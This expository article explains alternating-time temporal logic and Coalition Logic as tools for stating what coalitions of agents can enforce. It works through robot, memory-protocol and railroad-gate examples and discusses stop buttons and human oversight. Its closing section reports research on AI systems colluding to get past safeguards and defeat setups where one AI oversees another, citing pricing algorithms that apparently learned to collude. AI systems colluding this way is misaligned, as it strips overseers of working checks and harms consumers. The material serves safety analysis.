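# Writing safety goals for groups of agents as formulas about what coalitions can enforce

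## What does it mean to say that a group of agents can keep a system safe?

Strategic logics are formal languages for stating what agents can bring about. An agent is any component of a system that makes choices: a program, a robot, a person, or the environment the others work in. A coalition is any set of agents, including the empty set and the set of all agents, and its members need not share interests. The best-known strategic logic is alternating-time temporal logic (ATL). Its central formula, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, means that coalition A can ensure that the system's whole future course satisfies ψ, whatever the agents outside A do. If ψ is "the two vehicles never collide", the formula is an exact version of the claim that A can keep the vehicles safe.

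ATL comes from Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman's *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (conference version 1997, full version 2002). They had in mind hardware and software components that must work correctly in environments their designers do not control. The logic has since spread well beyond that use, and *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) ranks ATL and its extension ATL\* among the most widely used formalisms for reasoning about multi-agent systems. Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, independently drew on social choice theory to propose what became Coalition Logic, which covers what a group can guarantee in the next step. Enqvist and Goranko (2022), in *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games*, describe ATL as an extension of Coalition Logic to the long run.

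### Two robots at a narrow crossing

The running example is two robots facing each other at a crossing with room for one. In the starting state, w, both robots choose at the same time whether to go or wait. If both go, they collide, and the system enters c and stays there. If only robot 1 goes, it gets across and the system moves to d1; if only robot 2 goes, the system moves to d2. If both wait, the system stays in w. In d1, robot 2 alone decides whether to cross, and in d2, robot 1 alone decides. When the remaining robot crosses, the system enters b, where both robots are across, and stays there.

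| State | Who has a choice | What follows | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | both robots | go/go: c; go/wait: d1; wait/go: d2; wait/wait: w | none |
| d1 | robot 2 | go: b; wait: d1 | done1 |
| d2 | robot 1 | go: b; wait: d2 | done2 |
| c | nobody | c | crash |
| b | nobody | b | done1, done2 |

In the row for w, robot 1's move comes first.

### What "all runs" and "some run" leave out

A run is an infinite sequence of states that the system can pass through, such as w, w, d1, b, b, b and so on. Temporal logics describe runs. In linear-time temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli proposed for specifying computer systems in 1977, a system satisfies a formula when all its runs do. LTL therefore cannot express that something is merely possible. Computation tree logic (CTL), from the early 1980s, adds two quantifiers, ∀ for "on every run" and ∃ for "on some run".

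In the crossing example, the system violates the LTL condition "never a crash" because the condition fails on the run w, c, c, c, …. In CTL we can also say that some run avoids a crash, such as the one that stays in w for ever, and that some run contains one. But an engineer who programs robot 1 and has no control over robot 2 needs to know whether any program for robot 1 can rule out the crash, and neither logic can express this question.

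Alur and colleagues trace the gap to a difference between closed and open systems. A closed system's behaviour depends only on its own state, while an open system's behaviour also depends on its environment. Besides asking whether a property holds in all runs or in some run, we can ask whether an open system can make its own choices so that the property holds whatever the environment chooses. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise distinguishes temporal logics, which specify how things must or may go, from strategic logics, which specify who can make them go a particular way.

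Alur and colleagues take one illustration from the memory protocol of a multiprocessor called Gigamax. One requirement was that no processor should ever find itself permanently locked out of a memory cell. The CTL version demanded that at every point some run leads to processor a reading the cell, and some run to a writing it. But a run of that kind may need the cooperation of every other processor. The ATL version is

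∀G(⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write),

where G means "always" and F means "eventually". It requires that processor a can get its access no matter what the other processors do, which is closer to what "not locked out" ordinarily means.

Other researchers had asked the third question before 1997. In Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 theory of supervisory control, a machine has some controllable and some uncontrollable transitions, plus a set of safe states, and the problem is to find a controller that keeps the machine inside that set forever. Work on program synthesis was similar. These approaches kept the syntax of ordinary temporal logic and changed the rules for when a system satisfies a formula. ATL keeps one set of rules and names the coalition in the formula. The control problem becomes ⟨⟨control⟩⟩G safe, and a single formula can mention several coalitions or nest one claim about ability inside another.

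### Moves, strategies and outcome sets

ATL formulas are true or false in models called concurrent game structures. Each structure has a finite set of agents, a finite set of states, labels on the states, at least one available move for each agent in each state, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for every combination of moves in each state. In the crossing, δ(w, go, wait) = d1. Because every agent always has a move, every run is infinite. In a permanent state such as c, each robot has only one move and the system loops. In d1, robot 1 also has only one move, so robot 2's move determines the next state.

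Nothing in such a structure happens by chance. If wind can push a robot off course, the modeller has to add the wind as another agent with its own moves, and a guarantee for the robot must then hold whatever the wind does.

A strategy for an agent is a rule that gives a move for every possible history, a history being the finite sequence of states so far. (The definition assumes that agents see the whole state, which limited observation will upset.) Suppose now that each member of coalition A follows a strategy, and write F_A for the collection of these strategies. The outcome set out(q, F_A) contains every run from state q that can occur when the members of A follow F_A and the other agents do anything at all. The others need no strategy, no goal and no good sense. The formula then has this meaning:

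The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at state q if and only if the agents in A have strategies F_A such that every run in out(q, F_A) satisfies ψ.

"There are" comes before "for all", so the coalition fixes its strategies once, and those same strategies must succeed on every run in the outcome set. Alur and colleagues also describe this as a game between a protagonist and an antagonist. In each round, the protagonist picks moves for the members of A, then the antagonist picks moves for everyone else. The formula is true when the protagonist has a strategy that wins however the antagonist plays.

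The quantifiers of CTL are the two extreme cases of the coalition operator. The empty coalition fixes no moves, so its outcome set contains every run, and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ψ means the same as ∀ψ. The coalition of all agents fixes every move, which leaves exactly one run, so ⟨⟨all⟩⟩ψ means the same as ∃ψ. Each remaining set of agents has its own operator. In the crossing, these are ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩, which the engineer was missing.

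In an ATL formula, the part after the coalition is a condition on runs, built from a few temporal operators. We number the states of a run λ[0], λ[1], λ[2] and so on, where λ[0] is the present state.

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p ("next"): A has strategies such that on every run in the outcome set p holds at λ[1].
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p ("always"): on every such run p holds at λ[i] for all i ≥ 0.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p U q) ("until"): on every such run q holds at some λ[i], and p holds at every λ[j] with j < i.
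- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p ("eventually"): on every such run p holds at some λ[i]. This is short for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(true U p).

"Always" and "eventually" both include the present moment. Jamroga gives an example in which two robots push a carriage around a ring of three positions. With the carriage at position 0, he lists as true that robot 1 cannot ensure that the carriage is eventually at position 0. This is a slip by the book's own definition of F ("eventually"), because the carriage is already there.

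In ATL, each temporal operator comes directly after a coalition operator. ATL\* lifts this restriction and allows any LTL formula there, for instance ⟨⟨1⟩⟩(F done1 ∧ G¬crash), where a single strategy must achieve both parts. The restriction has a practical benefit, because a coalition that can enforce an ATL condition with strategies that depend on the history can also enforce it with memoryless strategies, which depend only on the current state. In ATL\*, the coalition may need memory. In Jamroga's example, a single robot with the goal F clean ∧ F delivered has to choose between the two jobs in the same state. With memory it does one job and then the other, but without memory it makes the same choice every time it returns to that state, so one job never gets done.

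### Safety conditions and liveness conditions

"Safety" has a narrower meaning in this literature than in everyday use. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) defines a safety property as a claim that something will not happen, and a liveness property as a claim that something must happen. In its first worked example, one process sends messages to another through a buffer, and one safety property is that the sender never puts a message into a full buffer. An example of a liveness property is that a program terminates when its input is correct.

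Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned the slogans into definitions. Let P be a condition on infinite sequences of states.

- P is a safety condition if every sequence that violates P has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy P. The bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair it.
- P is a liveness condition if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that satisfies P. However badly things have gone so far, the good thing can still come.

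G¬crash is a safety condition by this test, because a violating run has a first state with the label crash, and no later state can undo the violation. F done1 is a liveness condition, because any finite sequence of states can be extended to satisfy it by adding d1. In the crossing, F done1 does become impossible after a collision, since robot 1 can then never get across. It still counts as a liveness condition because Alpern and Schneider's definition ranges over all sequences of states, including those the system cannot produce. The definition therefore classifies the condition itself, not what a given system can still achieve.

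A log of the robots' movements can show that the safety condition G¬crash has failed, but no log, however long, can show by the definition alone that the liveness condition F done1 has failed, because robot 1 might cross one step after the log ends. Proofs of the two kinds of condition can also need different assumptions. Lamport could allow executions in which the same process takes every step when proving safety properties, but had to exclude them to prove liveness.

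Many conditions are neither safety conditions nor liveness conditions. For example, "p until q" combines a safety condition, that p does not fail before q happens, with a liveness condition, that q does happen. Alpern and Schneider proved that every condition on runs is the conjunction of a safety condition and a liveness condition. A goal that people would ordinarily call a safety goal, such as "the operator eventually gets the machine to stop", can be wholly or partly a liveness condition in the technical sense. The coalition operator can apply to either kind of condition.

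### Two formulas at the crossing

The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G¬crash is true at state w if robot 1 has at least one strategy whose outcome set contains no run with a crash. One such strategy is to wait after every history. The system then either stays in w forever or stays there until robot 2 goes, at which point it moves to d2 and remains there. It can enter c only if both robots go at once, and robot 1 never goes, so every run in the outcome set satisfies G¬crash.

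Robot 1 can guarantee this without robot 2's cooperation, even if robot 2 has a fault or a hostile programmer. But the guarantee is only about what robot 1 *can* do. The structure still contains the run w, c, c, c, …, and robot 1 may well end up on it if it follows some other strategy.

To show that ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F done1 is false at w, we have to find, for every strategy robot 1 might adopt, at least one run in the outcome set on which done1 never holds. There are two cases, depending on what the strategy prescribes as long as nothing has happened, that is, after the histories w, w w, w w w, and so on.

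1. At some point in this series the strategy prescribes "go". Then there is a run on which robot 2 waits up to the first such point and goes at exactly that step. The robots collide, the system stays in c, and done1 never holds.
2. The strategy prescribes "wait" after all of these histories. Then there is a run on which robot 2 also waits for ever. The system never leaves w, and done1 never holds.

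Every strategy falls under one of the two cases, so none works and the formula is false. Robot 1 can avoid a crash on its own, but it cannot guarantee that it gets across.

Jamroga's carriage behaves in a similar way. The two robots push in opposite directions with equal force, so the carriage moves only when exactly one of them pushes. From position 0, robot 1 can keep the carriage away from position 1 forever by waiting in position 0 and pushing in position 2. It cannot force the carriage to move to any other position, because robot 2 can copy its every move and hold the carriage still. However, a lone agent can sometimes enforce a liveness condition, and it cannot always enforce a safety condition. In state d1 of the crossing, robot 2 can enforce the liveness condition F done2 by itself, by going, while robot 1 cannot enforce the safety condition G¬done2.

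The formula ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F done1 is false, but the run that defeats the first kind of strategy requires robot 2 to drive into a collision at precisely the wrong moment, which a robot with its own reasons to cross is unlikely to do on purpose. Enqvist and Goranko call the demand for unconditional success against any behaviour "a somewhat extreme perspective", since real agents mix cooperation with competition. Jamroga concedes that logics of this kind are weak as game theory, because they amount to worst-case analysis in which a run either wins or loses. The worst-case view is useful when a formula is true, because the guarantee then doesn't depend on any guess about what the other agents are like. A false formula is much less informative, since robot 1 may still get across every time without a guarantee.

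Assumptions about the other agents can change whether a formula is true. Alur and colleagues define a variant, Fair ATL, that excludes runs in which an agent forever ignores a move it should eventually make. Suppose robot 2 may not wait in w forever. Then robot 1 can wait in w until robot 2 has gone, and cross from d2. Robot 1 gets across on every fair run, so the formula is true.

The order of the quantifiers matters here as well. No single behaviour of robot 2 defeats every strategy of robot 1. If robot 2 had to fix its strategy first and robot 1 knew it, robot 1 could always get across. It would go at once if robot 2's first move was to wait, and otherwise let robot 2 pass and then follow. So "for every strategy of robot 2 there is a run on which robot 1 gets across" is true at w, although ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F done1 is false. ATL has a separate operator for this weaker statement, written ⟦2⟧F done1,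 meaning that robot 2 cannot prevent robot 1 from crossing.

A small change to the hardware would have the same effect. If robot 1 had a sensor quick enough to react within a single step, it would have a third move in w, which is to go if robot 2 waits and wait if robot 2 goes. This move leads to d1 or d2, never to c, and from d2 robot 1 can cross on its own, so ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F done1 becomes true. Yet the new crossing has exactly the same runs as the old one, since the system could already pass from w to d1 and from w to d2, and no LTL or CTL formula can distinguish the two. Alur and colleagues give a similar example, in which a process sets a variable x and an environment sets a variable y. The environment can keep the two variables equal for ever only if it can react to the new value of x within the step, but the possible runs are the same whether or not it can. An engineer who wants to know whether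 robot 1 can guarantee that it gets across therefore has to establish whether the robot can react within the step.

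## How is a safety goal turned into a formula?

Once an engineer knows which moves each robot really has, they can choose a formula. "The robots must be safe at the crossing" could be expressed by several different formulas, and *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) notes that writing correct ones takes substantial expertise. The table shows four recurring patterns, each in its general form and then in a version for the crossing, with that version's truth value in the starting state w.

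| Goal | General formula | At the crossing, in w |
|---|---|---|
| The system never fails, whatever anyone does | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G safe | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬crash: false |
| A controller can keep the system safe | ⟨⟨control⟩⟩G safe | ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G¬crash: true |
| An ability is never lost, such as an operator's ability to stop the system | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped | ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨1⟩⟩G¬crash: false |
| A named agent cannot force harm | ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F harm | ¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩F crash: true |

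### What each pattern leaves open

The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G safe requires safety on every run, whatever the agents do, and gives more protection than any other pattern in the table. It is false in w because both robots may go, and true in d1, where only one robot still has to cross. It does not require the system to do anything useful, so two robots that cannot move would satisfy it.

The formula ⟨⟨control⟩⟩G safe is weaker. It is true if the controller has some strategy that keeps the system safe, but the controller may not use that strategy, and the strategy may be useless. For example, Robot 1 can avoid a crash by waiting forever. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* offers one remedy for useless strategies by attaching a condition on long-run average payoffs to each coalition operator. A single strategy must then keep the system safe and, for example, move enough goods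 per hour.

Putting ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G in front of a claim about ability means the ability must exist in every state the system can reach. Robot 1 can avoid a crash from w, but the system can get from w to c, where robot 1 can no longer avoid one. So in w, ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G¬crash is true but ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨1⟩⟩G¬crash is false.

Stop buttons are the obvious use for this pattern. *The Law of Stop* (2026) discusses Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, under which the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it, by a stop button or something similar, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". A robot that halts in the middle of the crossing has stopped, but not in a safe state, so a faithful formula would be

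⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F(stopped ∧ safe).

*The Law of Stop* objects that the law does not specify who may order a halt, or what follows when a stop fails or comes too late. Anyone who writes the formula has to decide who may order the halt, because the coalition must be named in the brackets. The timing is easier to miss. F sets no deadline, so the formula is true even if the system halts an hour after the damage. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, similarly argues that when an agent asks for permission after taking an irreversible action, the exchange is notification rather than control. If the halt must come before any harm, the engineer needs "until", as in ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩(¬harm U stopped).

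The formula can also be true of a system that runs forever because the operator never presses the button. It also leaves open whether the operator keeps the ability while committed to some other plan, because strategies in ATL are revocable, as Ågotnes and Goranko point out in *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*.

The last pattern, ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F harm, arises naturally in security. Jamroga, Konikowska and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability*, observe that most functional requirements say that authorised users can reach their legitimate goals, and many security requirements say that unauthorised users cannot compromise the system. The pattern is a weak property, though, because it means only that whatever strategy a adopts, at least one resulting run is free of harm.

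Neither robot can force a crash at the crossing, because the other can always wait, but they can still crash in the first step. Groups can often force outcomes that none of their members can force alone. Alur and colleagues state that for a condition to hold on every run of a composite system, it is necessary but not sufficient that no component can violate it alone.

Even if agent a cannot force harm, the other agents may be unable to prevent it. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor. Each steps to the north or the south side at the same moment, and they collide if they pick the same side. Robot 1 cannot force a collision, because robot 2 may pick the other side. Robot 2 cannot prevent one either, because robot 1 may pick the same side. So ¬⟨⟨1⟩⟩F crash is true and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩G¬crash is false. Alur and colleagues give a structure of the same form, although they treat the two claims as interchangeable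 in their introduction. That is correct when the agents take turns, but not when they move simultaneously.

### Being able to avoid a crash, and avoiding it

In w, the formulas ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G¬crash and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩G¬crash are both true, yet the robots crash if both go. Each formula means only that the robot it names has a strategy that prevents a crash, so an engineer could prove both formulas and the robots could still collide. The engineer also needs to prove that at least one robot follows such a strategy.

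Alur and colleagues describe a strategy as a controller that runs alongside the system and makes the system follow the strategy. For ATL goals the controller needs no memory, so it can be a map from states to moves. At the crossing, the engineer can remove robot 1's move "go" in w but keep it in d2. The system can then stay in w, or pass to d2 when robot 2 goes, and from there to b. It can no longer reach c, so ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬crash is true in the new structure.

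Checking ⟨⟨1⟩⟩G¬crash on the original structure shows that a safe controller exists, and checking ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬crash on the structure with a particular controller in place shows that this controller is safe. Someone still has to show that the robot's software matches the map.

None of this works when the agent is a person, because nobody can install a strategy in an operator. *The Law of Stop* calls the human at the stop point "a fragile instrument". A proof of ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F stopped shows that the operator has suitable moves available, but measurements are needed to find out whether the operator will notice the trouble, judge it correctly and act in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls for evaluations of oversight to cover detection, the quality and timing of interventions, cognitive load and recovery. Ability also depends on what the agents know. In *Specification and Verification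 of Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga and Penczek distinguish four levels of ability. At the lowest, a winning plan exists but the agents might be unable to carry it out, and at the highest, they know which strategy wins.

### The Gigamax protocol

The meaning of a formula depends heavily on whose ability it describes. For example, the Gigamax requirement is that no processor should be permanently locked out of a memory cell. Each processor in the machine keeps private copies of memory cells it has used recently, and a protocol keeps the copies consistent. Before a processor can write to a cell, the others have to give up their copies and it has to wait for its turn on a shared bus, so its access depends on what the rest of the machine does.

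The CTL version, ∀G(∃F read ∧ ∃F write), expresses only what Alur and colleagues call "collaborative possibility". Suppose a protocol lets another processor either release the cell or hold it for ever. The CTL formula is true because there is always a run on which that processor releases the cell, but processor a may still wait for ever. The ATL version is false because processor a cannot force the other processor to release the cell.

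The CTL formula is still worth checking, because if it fails, not even full cooperation would help. The original Gigamax design failed in this way. The checking program SMV found a sequence of thirteen steps after which two read requests blocked each other permanently, each tying up a bus that the other needed. Random simulation at 10,000 steps a second would have taken at least two years, on average, to find that sequence. The manufacturer's engineers then corrected the protocol.

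The ATL formula can be too strong. If the component that allots the bus counts as one of the other agents and can pass over processor a forever, then ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read is false regardless of the rest of the protocol. The designer would then have to add a fairness assumption, like the one under which robot 1 could guarantee that it gets across.

Claims about a component's own ability have another advantage when engineers assemble a system from parts. Alur and colleagues point out that if a component on its own satisfies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Fφ, so does any composite system that contains it, because the component's strategy already works against everything its surroundings might do. The corresponding CTL claim, ∃Fφ, can fail in the composite because the other parts may not act as that run requires.

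### The train and the gate

The longest worked example in the 2002 paper is a protocol for a train entering a railroad crossing. Two agents, the train and the gate controller (ctr), take turns. The move names here largely follow *Formalizing Alternating-time Temporal Logic in the Coq Proof Assistant* (Luna, Sierra and Zanarini, 2014).

| State | Labels | Who chooses | Moves and next states |
|---|---|---|---|
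| q0 | out | train | stay out: q0; request: q1 |
| q1 | out, request | controller | grant: q2; deny: q0; delay: q1 |
| q2 | out, grant | train | enter: q3; relinquish: q0 |
| q3 | in | controller | keep closed: q3; reopen: q0 |

Alur and colleagues list five formulas that are true in every state. Each starts with ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G, which corresponds to the English word "whenever".

1. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((out ∧ ¬grant) → ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩G out). Whenever the train is outside without a grant, the controller can keep it outside for ever. It only has to deny every request. The condition ¬grant matters, because in q2 the controller has already given permission and the train can enter at once.

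2. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(out → ctrG out). Whenever the train is outside, the controller cannot force it in. ctrG out means the same as ¬⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩F in, so this is the pattern "a named agent cannot force harm", with entry in the place of harm. The train can decline to make requests, and if it already has a grant it can relinquish it.

3. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(out → ⟨⟨ctr, train⟩⟩F in). Whenever the train is outside, the two agents can together get it in. The train requests, the controller grants, and the train enters. Neither can manage this alone.

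4. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(out → ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F(request ∧ ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩F grant ∧ ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩G¬grant)). Whenever the train is outside, it can bring about a state in which it has made a request and the decision is entirely the controller's. That state is q1. The controller can grant the request there, and it can also withhold the grant for ever. It can't do both, of course, but both abilities exist in q1, and together they express the fact that the controller decides.

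5. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(in → ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩X out). Whenever the train is in the gate, the controller can get it out in the next step, by reopening the gate.

The CTL formula ∀G(out → ∃G out), which is close to the first two, means that whenever the train is outside, there is a run on which it stays outside. It doesn't specify who can bring about such a run. Under the ATL formulas, the controller can keep out a train without a grant whatever the train does, and the train can stay out whatever the controller does. A railway company deciding where to put its safety equipment would want to know which of these it was relying on.

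Luna and colleagues proved all five formulas in Coq, a program for writing computer-checked proofs. They then let an unlimited number of trains compete for the gate, which makes the number of states infinite and rules out the usual automatic methods. They proved that the controller and any one train can together get that train in, whatever the other trains do. The train requests entry whenever the gate is open to requests, and the controller grants that train's request if there is one and otherwise rejects all requests. They also showed that neither the controller alone nor all the trains together can force any train in. In the two-agent model, ⟨⟨ctr, train⟩⟩F in is no stronger than the CTL claim ∃F in, because the coalition contains every agent. When there are other trains outside the coalition, the formula also guarantees that they can't keep the train out.

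### Labels and moves that the model leaves out

At a railroad crossing, most people would worry about a train hitting road traffic, but the model has no label for that and none of the five formulas refers to cars. The model has the labels "in" and "out", so somebody has to argue separately that a train which enters only with a grant won't hit anyone. The two-robot model has a similar gap. If robot 1 crosses alone and runs over a technician's foot, the system moves to d1, which is labeled only done1, so G¬crash remains true.

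Some models have no state in which the harm occurs. Luna and colleagues mention "at most one train is in the gate" as an example of what their controller must ensure. But each state of their many-train model records the identity of a single train in the gate, so no state can have two. The goal is true by construction, however badly the model allows the controller to behave, so proving it would provide no evidence about a real gate.

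To define a label such as "harm", a designer must know in advance what could go wrong, and stop mechanisms face the same difficulty. *Regulating AI Agents*, a 2026 study of the law, notes that a kill-switch with triggers works only if somebody can anticipate and specify the triggering events, which will often be impossible for agents that operate autonomously in novel situations. Rollbacks likewise need clearly defined safe states to return to.

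The list of moves matters just as much. In q0, the train can only stay out or make a request, so it cannot enter the gate without a grant. But real trains sometimes pass a signal at danger, so suppose we add a third move in q0, "enter anyway", which leads straight to q3. The controller has no choice to make in q0, so it cannot stop the train from entering on the next step. ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩G out is now false in q0, and so is the first of the five formulas. If the real train can ignore the signal, the guarantee was always false, and it came out true only because the table was missing a move. A proof checker would not catch this error, because the proof about the original table is correct.

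The fifth formula depends on a similar omission. In the model, reopening the gate also moves the train out of it. If the train had a move "break down" in q3 that kept it in the gate, the controller could no longer force it out in the next step.

For a simple guarantee ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, with no coalition operators inside ψ, a modeller can err on the safe side by listing every move that agents outside A might conceivably make, but only the moves that members of A can certainly make. Extra moves for outsiders can only enlarge the outcome sets, which makes the guarantee harder to satisfy. The rule is reversed for ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩F harm, where the danger is in omitting one of a's own moves. In the corridor, for example, robot 2 could force a collision if it had a sensor quick enough to let it match robot 1's side within the same step.

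A single model can't always provide a cautious test of every goal. To test whether the controller can keep the train out, we should give the train every move we can think of. To test whether the controller can force the train in, we should give the controller every move we can think of, and give the train only moves that are sure to work. An engineer who cares about both goals may need two models of the same crossing.

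## What can a coalition guarantee that its members cannot?

After an engineer has settled the moves and labels, whether a formula is true still depends on which agents are in the coalition. The table shows which coalitions at the crossing can enforce each of four goals from w.

| Goal | Nobody | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Both robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crash, ever: G¬crash | no | yes | yes | yes |
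| Robot 1 gets across: F done1 | no | no | no | yes |
| Both get across: F(done1 ∧ done2) | no | no | no | yes |
| A crash: F crash | no | no | no | yes |

Together, the robots can both get across safely. Robot 1 goes while robot 2 waits, then robot 2 goes, and the run is w, d1, b, b, b, …. The formula doesn't need to mention the crash, because the system never leaves the crash state c, so a run that reaches b cannot contain a collision. If the robots could recover from a collision and drive on, the engineer would have to write ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(¬crash U (done1 ∧ done2)). Neither robot alone can guarantee that both get across, since neither can guarantee even its own crossing.

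Together the robots can also force a crash by both going at once. Neither can do this alone, so the pair has more power than either robot to do harm as well as to get the work done.

### Larger coalitions and combined guarantees

In every row of the table, the answer may change from no to yes as the coalition grows, but never from yes to no. This holds in every concurrent game structure and is called coalition monotonicity: if A is a subset of B, then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ implies ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ψ.

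To prove this, suppose the strategies F_A enforce ψ. Let the members of A keep these strategies, and let the other members of B adopt any strategies. Every run that can now occur was already possible when only A had fixed its strategies, because the agents outside A could then act in any way. All those runs satisfy ψ, so B can enforce ψ.

Pauly (2001), in *Logic for Social Software*, mentions an apparent exception to the law from robot football. A team takes on a broken robot that always blocks the opponents' goal, and the team can no longer win. But a concurrent game structure contains all its agents from the start. If the broken robot was on the pitch before it joined the team, the team's strategies already had to succeed against anything it might do, so the team could not guarantee a win even then. If the robot arrived later, the structure has changed, and the law applies only within a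 single structure. Pauly remarks that modelling the case differently may remove the violation.

A second law, superadditivity, is that if coalitions A and B have no members in common, then ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ and ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ψ together imply ⟨⟨A∪B⟩⟩(φ ∧ ψ). To prove it, let A follow strategies that enforce φ while B follows strategies that enforce ψ. No agent receives two strategies, because no agent is in both coalitions. Every run that can then occur is in both coalitions' outcome sets, so it satisfies both φ and ψ.

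In general the conclusion is an ATL\* formula, because it combines two conditions on runs. With "next" or "always" it simplifies to an ATL formula, such as ⟨⟨A∪B⟩⟩G(p ∧ q). It doesn't simplify this way with "eventually", because p and q may hold at different times.

Superadditivity explains how the robots can together guarantee something that neither can guarantee alone. Robot 1 guarantees X(crash ∨ done1) by going in w, because the next state is then either c or d1. Robot 2 guarantees X¬crash by waiting. Together they guarantee both conditions, and the only possible next state that satisfies both is d1, so ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩X done1 is true. The law also combines unhelpful guarantees. Each robot can make sure that it never crosses, so together they can make sure that neither ever does.

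Superadditivity can fail when the coalitions share members. The pair can force a crash or get both robots across, but no joint strategy does both, because the system never leaves c or b once it enters either. The proof of superadditivity would need each robot to follow two strategies at once. Even one shared member can be enough for it to fail. Robot 1 can enforce G¬crash, and robots 1 and 2 together can enforce F crash, but no coalition can enforce both. An engineer who has proved separately that a team can achieve each of two goals still has to show that one joint strategy achieves both.

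Superadditivity also implies that if A can enforce ψ, the agents outside A cannot enforce ¬ψ. Otherwise, the two groups could follow their strategies at the same time and produce a run that both satisfies and violates ψ. Pauly calls this property regularity. A proof of ⟨⟨control⟩⟩G safe therefore also shows that the remaining agents, acting together, cannot force the system out of the safe states. By monotonicity, no smaller group of them can do so either.

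### Pauly's effectivity functions

Models of Pauly's Coalition Logic, the one-step part of ATL, can use an effectivity function E instead of moves. For each state, E lists the sets of next states that each coalition can force. A set X is in E(C) if the members of C have moves that lead to a state in X whatever the other agents do.

For state w of the crossing, we need to list only the smallest sets each coalition can force, because a coalition that can force a set can also force every set that contains it.

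| Coalition | Smallest sets it can force from w |
|---|---|
| Nobody | {w, d1, d2, c} |
| Robot 1 | {c, d1} by going, {w, d2} by waiting |
| Robot 2 | {c, d2} by going, {w, d1} by waiting |
| Both robots | {w}, {d1}, {d2}, {c} |

Superadditivity means that if two disjoint coalitions can each force the outcome into a set, together they can force it into the intersection of those sets. The intersection of {c, d1} and {w, d1} is {d1}, so the robots can together ensure that robot 1 crosses first.

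Pauly asked which effectivity functions come from actual games. Besides closure under larger sets, he needed four conditions:

- No coalition can force the empty set.
- Every coalition can force the set of all states.
- If the empty coalition cannot force X, all the agents together can force the complement of X.
- Disjoint coalitions can force the intersection of their sets.

Coalition monotonicity follows from these conditions. If a coalition can force X, it can still do so after new members join, because the new members can always force the set of all states, and the intersection of X with that set is X. Regularity follows too, since two opposed guarantees would have an empty intersection. By Pauly's theorem, any function that meets the conditions is the effectivity function of some game. So any proposed law about who can force what in one step either follows from the conditions or fails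 in some game. With infinitely many outcomes, the theorem needs a stronger condition called true playability, but *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) points out that this is equivalent to the original conditions when the set of outcomes is finite.

One of Pauly's smaller results may matter more for safety testing. He compares two games in which two players each choose l or r. In the first, the outcome is t if both choose r, and s otherwise. In the second, the outcome is always s. Each player alone has the same powers in both games: either can force s by choosing l, and neither can force t. But the two players together can force t only in the first game. If t is a payment that needs two approvals, even a complete list of what each player can force alone is not enough to determine whether the pair can make the payment.

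This kind of extra power is common. Pauly proves that if some individual can force each set that all the agents together can force, then one agent is a dictator who can force every possible outcome. If one agent could force outcome s and another could force a different outcome t, then by superadditivity they could force both at once, which is impossible. So the same agent must be able to force every outcome. In d1, robot 2 is a dictator and robot 1 adds nothing. There is no dictator in w. Over many steps, joint power can appear even if every state has a dictator. At the railroad gate, only one of the train and the controller has a choice in each state, yet it takes both of them to get the train in.

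Groups also make reasoning harder. In *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, Pauly (2002) shows that deciding whether a Coalition Logic formula is true in some model is PSPACE-complete. He attributes this to the agents' ability to combine strategies. Without that ability, the problem would be NP-complete, and so probably easier.

### How many agents have to collude to cause harm?

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. They worry about it mainly because several systems may together get past safeguards that would stop each one alone, and because many AI safety proposals, such as having one system oversee another, depend on the systems not cooperating. They also observe that developers test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will increasingly interact. Pauly's two games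 show why such tests can miss a danger completely.

Hammond and colleagues give a real example from the German petrol market, where stations began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets overall, which they take as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. They add that it may be hard to attribute any intention to collude to simple algorithms. A formula about ability avoids that difficulty because it describes what a group can force, not what its members intend.

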